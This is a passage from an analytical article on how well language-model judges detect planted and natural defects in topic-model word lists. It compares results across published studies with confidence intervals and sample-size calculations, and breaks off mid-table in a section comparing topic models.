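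Rates of 0 and 100 per cent cause another problem, because z is infinite at both. Fukui used a common correction, which adds half a flag and half a non-flag to each column of the two-by-two table before calculating the rates. Three models reported nothing in the divided reviews, so they flagged none of the 160 planted contradictions and raised no false alarms in 96 opportunities. Their d′ should be 0, but the correction gave rates of 0.31 and 0.52 per cent and a d′ of −0.17, which would mean that they flagged sound documents more readily than defective ones. Fukui treats the criteria of these models as meaningless for this reason. The correction would have given a d′ of 0 if there had been equal numbers of defective and clean items, which is a good reason to pair every altered topic list with one clean copy.

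## What the published tests found, judge by judge

The published tests lack clean controls, so they can compare judges only by the share of planted defects each judge found. That share varies widely, and a judge that does well on one kind of defect can do badly on another.

### Three judges in the first study

In the first study, published in February 2025, Tan and D'Souza sampled 100 ten-word topics from four topic models. The topics came from 20 Newsgroups and AGRIS, a collection of about 50,000 abstracts on food and agriculture. The number in each judge's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

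| Judge | Outliers, newsgroups | Outliers, abstracts | Duplicates, newsgroups | Duplicates, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 82% | 37% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 85% | 81% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90% | 93% | 84% | 81% |

The paper doesn't make clear whether there were 100 topics per collection or 100 in all. A split of 50 per collection is unlikely. Each list scored either 1 or 0, so 50 lists could produce only even percentages, and eight of the twelve rates are odd. The calculations below assume 100 lists per collection.

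Mistral's results show why testing a judge on one kind of defect is not enough. It missed about two thirds of the duplicates, even though the question named the anchor, but it was only 3 or 4 points behind Llama on outliers. A test with only outliers would have made it look like a reasonable judge.

Qwen had the highest rate in every column. It was about twice as large as the other two judges, so this study can't show whether its size or its training caused its higher rates.

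### Eight judges in the second study

The second study, from September 2025, is better suited to that question because it tested a small and a large judge from each of four model families. Tan and D'Souza also added a third collection of about 5,000 tweets and a third kind of defect, the nonword, which is a malformed or unrecognisable string. They gave each judge 100 altered topics per collection for each kind of defect, for a total of 7,200 verdicts.

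Each cell shows the detection rates, in per cent, for newsgroups, abstracts and tweets, in that order, with their average in brackets. The bottom row shows the averages across the eight judges, calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Billions of parameters | Nonwords | Outliers | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 4 | 98 / 100 / 93 (97) | 75 / 85 / 95 (85) | 94 / 87 / 79 (87) |
| Gemma-large | 27 | 100 / 100 / 97 (99) | 91 / 86 / 99 (92) | 92 / 81 / 79 (84) |
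| Llama | 8 | 81 / 83 / 39 (68) | 86 / 83 / 96 (88) | 92 / 85 / 87 (88) |
| Llama-large | 70 | 92 / 99 / 71 (87) | 86 / 87 / 97 (90) | 99 / 94 / 94 (96) |
| Mistral | 8 | 68 / 76 / 34 (59) | 77 / 81 / 85 (81) | 92 / 71 / 75 (79) |
| Mistral-large | 24 | 97 / 100 / 69 (89) | 84 / 88 / 98 (90) | 97 / 89 / 89 (92) |
| Qwen | 7 | 85 / 98 / 69 (84) | 76 / 82 / 94 (84) | 93 / 91 / 89 (91) |
| Qwen-large | 72 | 95 / 99 / 75 (90) | 88 / 88 / 98 (91) | 98 / 98 / 89 (95) |
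| All judges | | 90 / 94 / 68 (84) | 83 / 85 / 95 (88) | 95 / 87 / 85 (89) |

No judge was best at finding all three defects. Gemma-large found the most nonwords and the most outliers but came seventh out of eight on duplicates, where Llama-large was best. Qwen-large's averages ranked second on outliers and duplicates and third on nonwords.

Tan and D'Souza also give each judge an overall average. Gemma-large and Qwen-large tie at 92 per cent, and the small Llama comes second from last at 81. That ranking depends heavily on nonwords. On outliers and duplicates alone, the small Llama and Gemma-large tie at 88 per cent. Based on these figures, a user who removes nonwords before running the judge would have little reason to prefer Gemma-large, which is more than three times the size of the small Llama.

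The paper's discussion gives lower averages for duplicates than its results table: 94 per cent against 96 in the table for Llama-large, 94 against 95 for Qwen-large, 90 against 91 for Qwen, 83 against 87 for Gemma and 73 against 79 for Mistral. The five lower figures match the averages for abstracts and tweets alone, so Tan and D'Souza seem to have left out the newsgroups. The table's averages are the ones to use because they agree with the separate rates for all three collections.

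### How precise the rates are

A judge that finds 77 planted words in 100 lists might find 72 or 83 in another 100. The Wilson interval is a standard estimate of this uncertainty that also works for rates close to 0 or 100 per cent:

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of lists, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. Neither study reports intervals, so the next table gives intervals calculated from some of the published rates.

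| Found in 100 lists | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 29 | 21% to 39% |
| 37 | 28% to 47% |
| 77 | 68% to 84% |
| 85 | 77% to 91% |
| 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% |

In the first study, Mistral found 77 per cent of the newsgroup outliers and Qwen found 90. The two intervals overlap slightly, but the better check is the margin of error on the gap itself:

1.96 × √( 0.77 × 0.23 / 100 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 100 ) = 0.10

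The gap between Qwen and Mistral is therefore 13 points, give or take 10, so Qwen's true detection rate is probably higher. Llama's 4-point lead over Mistral has a margin of error of 11 points, so it is no evidence of a real difference.

The averages in the second study are more precise because each comes from 300 lists. The margin of error is about 4 points for a rate between 85 and 90 per cent, and about 5 points for the gap between two such rates. The four large judges all found between 90 and 92 per cent of outliers, and those differences are too small to rank them. The small Mistral found 81 per cent, which is clearly lower.

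Even these margins are somewhat optimistic. Eight judges make 28 pairs, so one or two pairs would probably appear to differ by chance even if all the judges were equally good. The lists are also not fully independent, because four topic models fitted to the same collection tend to find similar themes. A judge that can't recognize printer brands, for instance, may miss planted words in several printer topics. The margins also don't account for any effect of choosing the planted words by hand.

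### Small and large versions

The second study allows 36 comparisons between a small judge and the large one from the same family, one for each combination of collection and kind of defect. The large judge found more defects in 30 of them, the same number in four and fewer in two. On average, the share it found was 14 percentage points higher for nonwords, 6 points higher for outliers and 5 points higher for duplicates.

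Both exceptions are in Gemma's detection of duplicates. The small version found 94 per cent of them in newsgroup topics and 87 per cent in abstracts, while the large version found 92 and 81 per cent. The two tied on tweets. Over all three collections, the small version leads by 3 points with a margin of error of 6, so the difference could be due to chance. Even so, the large version is unlikely to be more than about 3 points better, although it has nearly seven times as many parameters.

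The benefit of size also varied between the other families. The large Llama scored 20 points higher than the small one on nonwords and 8 points higher on duplicates, but only 2 points higher on outliers, which is well within the margin of error. The large Mistral scored higher than the small one by 29 points on nonwords, 9 on outliers and 12 on duplicates. The small Mistral had the lowest average on every defect, so it also had the most room to improve.

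The models in each pair differed in more than size. Tan and D'Souza compressed the large models to 4 bits per parameter to save memory, while the small ones ran at 16 bits. Compression can make a model less accurate, so the large models might have done better without it. The small Llama is also version 3.1 while the large one is version 3.3, and the two Mistral models belong to different product lines.

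Across model families, a judge's size is a poor guide to how well it performs. The small Gemma had the fewest parameters of any judge, yet it found 97 per cent of nonwords, compared with 90 per cent for Qwen-large (72 billion parameters) and 87 per cent for Llama-large (70 billion). On tweets, it led Qwen-large by 18 points, with a margin of error of 10 points.

Llama-large and Qwen-large also needed about nine times as much computing time as their small versions, and Gemma-large and Mistral-large about five times as much. The small Llama is a reasonable candidate for a user who only wants to find outliers, since the large one's extra computing time brings an uncertain gain of 2 points. The case for a larger Llama is much stronger if the user also needs to find duplicates.

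Model sizes can't be compared across the two studies because the tests differed. Qwen-14B found 90 and 93 per cent of outliers in two collections in the first study, and Qwen-large found 88 per cent in both collections in the second, but the second study used different lists and planted words and allowed the judge to answer "No outliers". Mistral's rate for newsgroup duplicates rose from 37 to 92 per cent between the studies, with a different Mistral model and a changed question. Llama's rates also changed, although the model was the same.

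### Effects of the collection

Of the three collections, tweets were the easiest for detecting outliers but the hardest for detecting nonwords and, on average, duplicates. On tweets, Gemma-large found 99 per cent of outliers but only 79 per cent of duplicates. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the collection and the kind of defect.

All eight judges found more planted outliers in tweet topics than in either of the other collections. Tan and D'Souza suggest that tweet topics may have a sharper focus, but in their ordinary evaluation, these topics had the lowest coherence ratings of the three collections and contained more words that didn't fit. A planted word should be harder to find in such lists, so the judges may have been more willing to flag words from tweets. The planted words may also have been more obvious, since Tan and D'Souza chose them separately for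 each list.

The judges detected duplicates most easily in newsgroup topics, with an average of 95 per cent, compared with 87 for abstracts and 85 for tweets. Tan and D'Souza attribute this to repetitive terminology, which they think is easier to detect in newsgroup topics than in scientific writing or informal tweets. Another possible reason is that recognising duplicates in a technical field takes specialist knowledge. Neither explanation has been tested, and a tester would need to plant duplicates of similar difficulty in each collection to distinguish between them.

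The first study shows the same pattern between newsgroups and abstracts. All three judges found fewer duplicates in the abstracts than in the newsgroups, by 3 to 8 points, and slightly more outliers, by 3 to 5 points. In the second study, the average differences were 8 points for duplicates and 2 for outliers. The result for duplicates is more believable because both studies found it, but the difference for outliers is too small to rely on.

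Agreement among the eight judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tan and D'Souza planted the words by hand and so probably showed every judge the same lists. An easy set of planted words would then raise every judge's rate. In the extreme case, all the judges would miss the same words. Eight judges would then give no more information about a collection than one, and the 8-point difference for duplicates would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

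### Planted nonwords

Topic models sometimes return strings that aren't words, such as typing errors, broken fragments or remnants of computer code. Tan and D'Souza tested whether judges notice such strings by inserting one invalid string by hand into a clean list. The string was misspelled or garbled (such as "envrnmnt" or "x%ag8"), an obscure abbreviation, or a word with some characters changed. In the ordinary question, they asked the judge to list malformed words and very rare abbreviations, or to return an empty list if there were none.

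Six of the eight judges found at least 98 per cent of the nonwords in topics from the agricultural abstracts. Every judge's rate was lowest on tweets. Llama's rate fell from 83 per cent on abstracts to 39 on tweets, and Mistral's fell from 76 to 34. Mistral-large found every nonword in the abstracts but missed nearly a third of those in the tweets. Only the two Gemma models found more than 90 per cent of the nonwords in the tweets.

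Tan and D'Souza suggest that odd strings are hard to distinguish from the informal style of tweets. The tweet topics they print contain the non-dictionary words "gainz", "mombiz", "hashtagofthe" and "marathontraine". A judge that reports "marathontraine" instead of the planted string has still found a real fault. The answer key is also less certain for tweets, where "envrnmnt" could be a deliberate shortening, than for scientific abstracts, where it is almost certainly an error.

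Slang can be hard to tell from nonwords. Tan and D'Souza, for example, describe "mida", from a tweet topic, as valid slang that a judge wrongly called a nonword, but they don't explain what the word means. They attribute the mistake to Gemma in one passage and use it to illustrate Llama's behaviour in another.

Gemma's high detection rates don't seem to come from flagging everything. In ordinary evaluation, where the lists were unaltered, the small Gemma reported an average of 0.26 nonwords per topic and Llama reported 1.22, nearly five times as many. But Llama found only 68 per cent of the planted nonwords, while the small Gemma found 97 per cent. The paper's discussion refers to Llama's "higher nonword detection rates" in the planted test, but Llama ranks second from last in the results table.

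The planted test adds "a explanation of why this is invalid" to the ordinary question. The description doesn't make clear whether the prompt supplies this explanation or asks the judge for one. If the prompt supplies it, the test is easier than ordinary use.

Some of the planted strings may also be detectable without a language model. A rule that flags any string containing a digit or a symbol would find "x%ag8", and a spellchecker would find "envrnmnt". Tan and D'Souza argue that language models handle unusual spellings better than dictionaries do, but they don't report testing a dictionary on the same lists. On the abstracts, a dictionary might have matched the best judges with very little computation. On the tweets, it would also have flagged "gainz" and many hashtags, so the comparison would be more informative there.

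### How many lists a comparison needs

A tester who wants to choose between two judges can work out in advance how many lists to prepare. If each judge sees its own separate set of lists, the number needed per judge is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates the tester expects, and d is the difference between them. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between two equal judges to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80 per cent power).

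| Expected detection rates | Lists per judge |
|---|---|
| 75% and 90% | 97 |
| 80% and 90% | 196 |
| 85% and 90% | 683 |
| 90% and 92% | about 3,200 |

With 100 lists per judge, a test can reliably detect a gap of about 15 points at these rates. Distinguishing a judge that finds 85 per cent from one that finds 90 per cent takes nearly 700 lists per judge. Detecting the 2-point gaps among the large judges on outliers would take thousands.

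Showing both judges the same lists can reduce these numbers considerably. If both find the planted word, or both miss it, the list doesn't help to decide which judge is better. Only the lists on which they differ matter, and there may be few of them because some planted words are difficult for any judge. The number of shared lists needed is approximately:

n = 7.85 × ( s − d² ) / d²

Here s is the share of lists on which only one of the two judges finds the defect. Suppose one judge finds 85 of 100 planted words, the other finds 90, and both miss the same 8. The first judge misses 7 that the second finds, and the second misses 2 that the first finds. They differ on 9 lists, so s is 0.09 and the tester needs about 275 lists instead of 683.

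| How far the misses overlap | Lists on which the judges differ | Lists needed |
|---|---|---|
| Not related | 22% | 683 |
| 8 misses per 100 lists in common | 9% | 275 |
| The better judge's misses are all shared | 5% | 149 |

If the misses are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of lists needed per judge. But the tester still prepares only one set of lists instead of two, and preparing them takes the most effort. In the second study, each planted test took about 3 minutes per run, while someone had to choose every planted word by hand.

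Pairing the judges' results list by list could also make the published comparisons more precise. In the first study, if Qwen found every newsgroup outlier that Mistral found plus another 13, the margin of error on their 13-point gap would fall from 10 points to less than 7. But Tan and D'Souza report only totals, which don't show how many lists the two judges disagreed on. Anyone who publishes a new test can make paired comparisons possible by releasing each judge's result for each list.

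### Newer judges

The two studies tested ten different models in total, all openly available and released in 2024 or early 2025. Six have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and none is close in capability to the strongest models of late 2026. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either test on a model released in 2026, so the detection rates of current judges are unknown.

Researchers still use language models to grade topics by word intrusion, though the models are often older ones. Denley and colleagues, writing in November 2026, had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, look for an intruder among five topic words.

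The closest recent result is in *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They wanted topic models to produce ten words describing a label that people had already chosen, such as "biochemistry". To check whether the words belonged together, they added an intruder from another label's words and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to find it. The lists therefore had eleven words, as in the planted tests described here.

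The table compares GPT-5.1's results on lists from Labeled LDA, an older topic model, and on lists from the model Zheng and colleagues propose. Each rate is an average of three runs.

| Collection | Number of labels | Labeled LDA | Proposed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills in the US Congress, broad labels | 20 | 27% | 100% |
| Bills in the US Congress, narrow labels | 20 | 33% | 93% |
| Medical abstracts | 5 | 20% | 100% |
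| Scientific papers, broad labels | 7 | 19% | 100% |
| Scientific papers, narrow labels | 33 | 60% | 93% |

The judge and the task were the same in both columns, so the lists probably account for most of the difference. Labeled LDA's list for computer science begins with "use", "system", "network", "propose", "base", "method" and "model". Its list for mechanical engineering includes "result" and "study". If either were the intruder in the computer science list, even an excellent judge could only guess.

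GPT-5.1 found every intruder in the clearest lists, but the samples were small. A perfect score on 20 lists is compatible with a true detection rate of 84 per cent, and repeating the same lists three times adds little information about other lists. Zheng and colleagues also planted no duplicates or nonwords, and every list contained an intruder, so their results can't substitute for GPT-5.1's score on either of the 2025 tests.

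## Whether finding planted defects predicts finding natural ones

All these detection rates are for words that a tester added, but users want to know whether a judge will find the faults that topic models produce on their own. Tan and D'Souza present the planted tests as a way to validate the outlier and duplicate counts before using them on unaltered topics at scale. They assume that a judge that finds "Shakespeare" in a topic on renewable energy will also find "bug" in a topic on scientific reasoning. Neither 2025 study checks this assumption, because nobody marked the natural defects by hand.

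### Arguments for and against planted defects

Planting defects lets the tester control which errors appear. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. Comparable natural errors would have been hard to find in all six, so the researchers planted errors in correct reasoning and checked by hand that each altered copy contained only the intended one. Adding one word to a topic list gives the tester the same control.

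Planting also guarantees that there is a defect to find. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted bugs to train and test CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code. They did so because many unaltered answers contain no serious error, and because people who check a review often fail to notice an important error that it missed. Both reasons apply equally to topics.

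Planted errors can be subtle. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), every wrong number planted in a mathematical solution differs from the right one by one or two, has two digits swapped, or has a single digit changed.

The main argument against planted outliers is that they are easier to spot than natural ones. A tester choosing a word by hand picks one that plainly doesn't belong, so that people can't dispute the answer key. A topic model puts a word in a list because of how people used it in the documents, so a natural outlier often has some connection to the theme. A judge can accept the word because of that connection. Natural outliers also come in groups, as in the food topic with six of them, which makes the theme harder to identify. In the 2025 studies, planted duplicates were easier to find for another reason, which is that the question named the anchor.

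### Two Qwen judges with similar scores and different counts

The second study allows a partial check because all eight judges also assessed unaltered topics. The table shows their detection rates for planted defects alongside the average number of defects they reported in the unaltered topics.

| Judge | Planted outliers found | Outliers named per unaltered topic | Planted duplicates found | Duplicate pairs named per unaltered topic |
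|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 85% | 1.69 | 87% | 2.40 |
| Gemma-large | 92% | 1.71 | 84% | 1.34 |
| Llama | 88% | 1.67 | 88% | 2.65 |
| Llama-large | 90% | 2.19 | 96% | 1.31 |
| Mistral | 81% | 1.01 | 79% | 3.39 |
| Mistral-large | 90% | 1.63 | 92% | 1.79 |
| Qwen | 84% | 2.21 | 91% | 0.65 |
| Qwen-large | 91% | 2.90 | 95% | 2.58 |

The two Qwen judges found 91 and 95 per cent of planted duplicates, but on unaltered topics the large Qwen named four times as many pairs as the small one. Their counts also had a correlation of −0.62, so where one reported more duplicates, the other tended to report fewer. Tan and D'Souza don't say whether they calculated this over single topics or over averages for whole topic models. Either way, a user looking for the least repetitive topics could reach opposite conclusions depending on which judge they used.

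At least one of the two detection rates must be a poor guide to ordinary use. The small Qwen named 0.65 pairs per topic. If it finds 91 per cent of natural duplicates, as it does of planted ones, there would be only 0.65 / 0.91, or about 0.71, real duplicates per topic, even if every pair it named was correct. The large Qwen named 2.58 pairs per topic, so nearly three quarters of them would be false alarms. If instead the large Qwen is mostly right and topics contain an average of two real duplicates, the small Qwen finds at most a third of them.

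Only a human answer key could settle which count is closer to the truth, but the judges' ratings suggest that the large Qwen raised false alarms. Both Qwen judges rated the same topics for repetitiveness, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.98. The large Qwen gave the best average rating of all eight judges (2.54, where 3 means the least repetition), yet it named more duplicate pairs than five of the other seven. That count is hard to reconcile with its rating, while the small Qwen's low count fits its rating well. The judges' general habit of pairing words that are merely related also points towards false alarms by the large Qwen.

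The printed examples don't help, because they come only from the small judges. They also aren't typical of the small Qwen, which named seven pairs in the two topics shown but averaged 0.65 per topic.

Tan and D'Souza also misdescribe these counts in their discussion. In their table, the large versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral named far fewer duplicates than the small ones, and only the large Qwen named more. Averaged over the four families, the large judges named 23 per cent fewer. But Tan and D'Souza write that the large Gemma, Llama and Mistral named more, with an average increase of 23 per cent, so the figure in the text probably has the wrong sign.

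Across all eight judges, detection rates are only loosely related to the number of defects reported in unaltered topics, so one is a poor guide to the other. The correlations, calculated from the published averages, are 0.53 for outliers, −0.46 for duplicates and −0.15 for nonwords. None is distinguishable from zero, which with eight judges would require a correlation of about 0.71 in either direction. The small Mistral found the fewest planted duplicates but named the most pairs in unaltered topics. Even a strong correlation would not have shown that the planted test works, because a high count can consist of correct answers or false alarms.

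### Judges that disagree about the same list

The outlier counts show the same problem. Gemma-large and Qwen-large found almost the same share of planted outliers, but Qwen-large flagged 70 per cent more words in unaltered topics. The next table lists the words that the four small judges flagged in three newsgroup topics.

| Topic words | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voice, modem, dsp, compression, cheap, clipper, software, phone, hardware, data | clipper | clipper | clipper | clipper, cheap |
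| monitor, screen, centris, adapter, mac, viewsonic, resolution, spec, vram, cable | mac, spec | mac | mac, centris | vram, mac, spec |
| faq, soda, posting, berkeley, monthly, info, archive, associate, revision, document | soda, berkeley | soda, monthly | soda | soda, monthly, berkeley |

Tan and D'Souza take Qwen's choice of "cheap" as a sign of a stricter standard, but a stricter judge isn't necessarily a better one. The ranking of the judges on this list depends on whether "cheap" belongs in the first topic, which nobody has checked. "Clipper", the telephone encryption chip, very probably does belong. If "cheap" is the real outlier, Qwen is the only judge that found it, and the other three each have one miss and one false alarm. If people in the newsgroup were discussing cheap hardware for encrypting calls, "cheap" belongs too, and Qwen has two false alarms while the others have one each.

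The judges showed a different weakness on the monitor topic. The Centris was a Macintosh computer, so "mac" and "centris" should either both belong or both be outliers. All four judges flagged "mac", but only Mistral also flagged "centris", perhaps because the other three did not know the name. The posts were probably about connecting monitors to Macs, which would make both words part of the theme and explain "adapter" and "vram" (video memory). Planting an unrelated word would not have revealed this possible gap in the judges' knowledge.

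### The kind of error, and how often it occurs

Researchers in other fields have planted errors for judges more systematically. In an early large test, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024, *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*) had GPT-4-Turbo alter good answers in specific ways, such as reversing a fact or using the wrong unit, and students checked the results. The set contained 2,400 altered answers in 22 categories, including 516 with harmless alterations. On average, five judges missed the damage in more than half of cases.

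Results varied widely around the average. When GPT-4-Turbo gave only a score, it failed to mark down 73 per cent of the damaged long-form answers and 67 per cent of the damaged factual ones, but only 22 per cent of those with damaged reasoning. In their explanations, some judges also described an error without lowering the score, as Ghafouri later found with clinical records.

Those judges are now old, but in newer tests detection still depends on the kind of damage. In *RubricRobustness*, graders reliably caught answers whose meaning the researchers had reversed, but often failed to penalise answers padded with irrelevant text. *Seeing Isn't Believing* extends the method to judges of images, with more than 4,000 altered outputs. In some cases, the judges missed over half of the errors, and had particular trouble with fine spatial details.

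The detection rate for a mixed set of planted errors depends on the mixture. Doddapaneni and colleagues based their categories on common failures of language models, which makes the errors more realistic, but the number of items in each category reflects the design of the test rather than how often each error occurs. A tester who knows how often each kind occurs naturally can correct for this by multiplying the detection rate for each kind by that kind's share of natural errors and adding the results. The correction works only if planted and natural errors of the same kind are equally hard to find.

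### Engineering solutions with planted and natural errors

That condition failed badly in one case where researchers had both kinds of error. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) planted one defect in each of 120 correct solutions to engineering problems. Sixty defects changed one digit of an intermediate result. The other 60 were conceptual errors that misstated a rule or formula but left every number unchanged. For example, one solution defined the hydraulic radius of a channel as perimeter divided by area, instead of area divided by perimeter, but still calculated it correctly.

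| Judge | Planted digit slips found | Planted conceptual errors found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43 of 60 | 16 of 51 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

No judge flagged any of the original steps. MiMo's total for conceptual errors is 51 because some of its calls returned no reply.

Gull and colleagues also had engineers mark every step in 300 solutions that language models had written. The solutions with correct final answers contained 178 flawed steps, 175 of which were calculation slips. Given that mix of errors, MiMo's results on planted errors predict that it would find about 71 per cent of the flawed steps.

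MiMo found far fewer in ordinary use. A program first rechecked the arithmetic, and MiMo then read every step the program had not flagged. Together they found 64 of the 178 flawed steps inside correct answers (36 per cent). Only 7 of MiMo's 15 flags were right, so the program must have found the other 57. That left 121 flawed steps for MiMo, of which it caught 7, or about 6 per cent. Gull and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from their published rates if both checks covered the same solutions.

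The comparison puts MiMo at a disadvantage because the program had already removed the errors that were easiest to check mechanically. Many of the remaining slips may have been tiny, such as a wrong last digit, while the planted slips could fall on any digit. MiMo also saw the planted errors one step at a time, but this probably mattered less, because it found about the same share of conceptual errors when it received all the unflagged steps (19 of 60). Even so, MiMo found 72 per cent of planted slips and 6 per cent of natural ones, a gap too large for the first figure to serve as an estimate of the second.

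People, too, can find planted errors much easier to recognize than natural ones. Before using their problem templates, Gull and colleagues had three engineers in each of five fields review them, with four planted defects mixed in for each field. All 15 engineers rejected every planted defect. But the chemical engineering reviewers agreed only 77 per cent of the time about which real templates to accept.

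### CriticGPT and bugs that people had already found

Planted errors can also be harder to find than natural ones. McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on bugs that contractors inserted into code and on natural bugs that an earlier reviewer had noticed. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average. The contractors tried to insert bugs that a language-model reviewer would miss at least once in three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.

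The natural bugs were an unusually easy sample, since a person had already caught every one of them. A collection of known topic-model faults could have the same bias, because users report obvious outliers, such as "bug" in a list of science words, but miss subtler ones.

Without the search step that helps it write longer reviews, CriticGPT missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but on the natural bugs its reviews could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues suggest that this version was more cautious about reporting problems and that ChatGPT had received more training. CriticGPT may also have become especially good at recognising inserted bugs because most of its training examples contained them. The two measures also differ slightly, because the miss rate concerns a particular bug and comprehensiveness concerns the whole review.

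Other results from the same study support planting defects. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT also caught more natural bugs and made fewer false claims about them than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reviewed the example again with its comments, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24 per cent of cases. A second reviewer without such comments gave a similarly poor rating only 6 per cent of the time. Training on planted errors had therefore produced a model that could find natural ones, even though its score on planted errors did not reliably show how it compared with ChatGPT.

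### Errors that the judge makes itself

Testers can only plant errors that they recognise. A judge may share some of the misunderstandings that cause natural errors, and it will tend to mark those errors as correct. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes a clear case from September 2026.

Gozel had one language model write short Python programs in repeated rounds, keeping those that scored best on visible tests and on ratings from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge overlapping ranges of numbers. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 scored highly but failed hidden tests. The failing programs usually joined ranges that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge correctly described what the faulty line did, but gave it as a reason for full marks.

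When Gozel asked the same judge to write the program itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts, and its own programs contained versions of the same mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved the task in all three attempts. With Haiku as the judge, only 4 of 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The experiment had only four tasks, and two of them produced no such failures. But *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) cites earlier work with a similar result. In that work, models located errors by correcting a student's solution, and their success depended on whether they could solve the problem themselves.

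The same thing can happen with topic words. A judge that treats "soda" only as a drink will wrongly call it an outlier in a list about a Berkeley file archive, even if it finds every planted "Shakespeare". Planting more unrelated words would not expose this problem, because the judge already classifies those words correctly.

A tester can look for such gaps cheaply by having the judge do the underlying task first. Gozel's version took 12 calls per judge and cost between 3 and 15 pence. For topics, the tester could ask the judge what "soda", "clipper" and "centris" mean in newsgroup posts from the early 1990s, and check the answers against the posts. A judge that gets many of these wrong will probably do worse on real topics from that collection than its detection rate suggests.

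### The same debate in software testing

Programmers have argued about planted errors for much longer. They measure how good a set of tests is by making small changes to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counting how many of the altered versions, called mutants, fail the tests. The method is useful only if tests that catch mutants also catch real faults.

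Studies have given mixed answers. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005), Andrews, Briand and Labiche found that automatically generated mutants behaved much like real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues examined 357 real faults from five open-source programs. They found that test sets that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests ran.

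Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) challenged this kind of evidence in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* A larger set of tests catches more mutants and more real faults simply because it is larger. When they compared sets of the same size, the correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults was weak. But the sets that caught the most mutants still found more real faults than randomly chosen sets of equal size.

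A judge's criterion, or how readily it flags a defect, can confound the comparison just as the number of tests can. A judge that flags more readily will find more planted outliers and more natural ones, whatever its sensitivity. Planted and natural detection rates could therefore correlate across judges only because the judges have different criteria. A tester can rule this out by comparing judges with similar false-alarm rates, or by using d′ for both kinds of defect.

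### Checking a judge against natural defects

To test the assumption directly, the tester can have people label some natural defects by hand, then compare the judge's detection rates for natural and planted defects. The tester draws perhaps 60 unaltered topics at random from the collection the judge will assess. Choosing topics that users have complained about would repeat the bias in CriticGPT's natural bugs. Two or three people who know the documents then mark every outlier and duplicate before anyone looks at the judge's answers. They need to read whole lists, because checking only the words the judge flagged can't reveal what it missed.

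Gull and colleagues' study is a good model for labelling. Three experts independently marked every solution in their field, gave written reasons for each step they called wrong, and later marked some solutions again without seeing their first answers. They then reviewed the steps they had disagreed on. For topics, the readers could label ten of the lists again a week later. If the readers often change their minds about a word, its label is too uncertain to count against the judge.

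The judge then answers its ordinary question about the same topics. Suppose the readers agree on 60 natural outliers and the judge finds 39 of them (65 per cent), after finding 90 of 100 planted ones. The gap is 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the planted test clearly overstated the judge's ability. If the judge instead finds 51 of the 60 (85 per cent), the gap is 5 points, with a margin of 11. That is reassuring, but the real gap could still be as large as 16 points. These margins treat the words as independent, so they are slightly too narrow if several outliers come from the same list.

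Natural duplicates take more work to find because strict ones are rare. If only one topic in five contains a duplicate, the readers would need 300 topics to find 60 that do. A quicker first step is to check the pairs the judges flag. At their average rates, the small Qwen would flag about 32 pairs in 50 topics and the large Qwen about 129. Reading those 161 pairs would show whether most of the large Qwen's extra pairs are real duplicates or just related words, such as "document" and "archive". It would not reveal duplicates that both judges missed.

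The labelled sample can also improve later planted tests. Suppose the judge that found 65 per cent of natural outliers also found 97 per cent of planted names like "Shakespeare", 88 per cent of planted words from unrelated topics and 68 per cent of planted words from closely related topics. The rate for closely related topics is nearest the natural rate, so those words are the best choice for testing the next judge on that collection. The tester should first check that the two rates are also close for a second judge, since they could be close for one judge by coincidence.

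## Relying on one judge, on several, or on a corrected count

A judge that does well on planted defects can still lead a user to choose the wrong topic model. In their first study, Tan and D'Souza compared four kinds of topic model by having three judges count outliers in 100-topic models of the newsgroup posts. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard statistical method, treats each document as a mixture of topics. ProdLDA is a version of LDA that uses a neural network, and CombinedTM adds numerical representations of meaning from a language model. BERTopic clusters the documents by meaning.

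The table gives the average number of outliers per topic. The last column averages the three judges and does not appear in the study.

| Topic model | Mistral | Llama | Qwen | Average |
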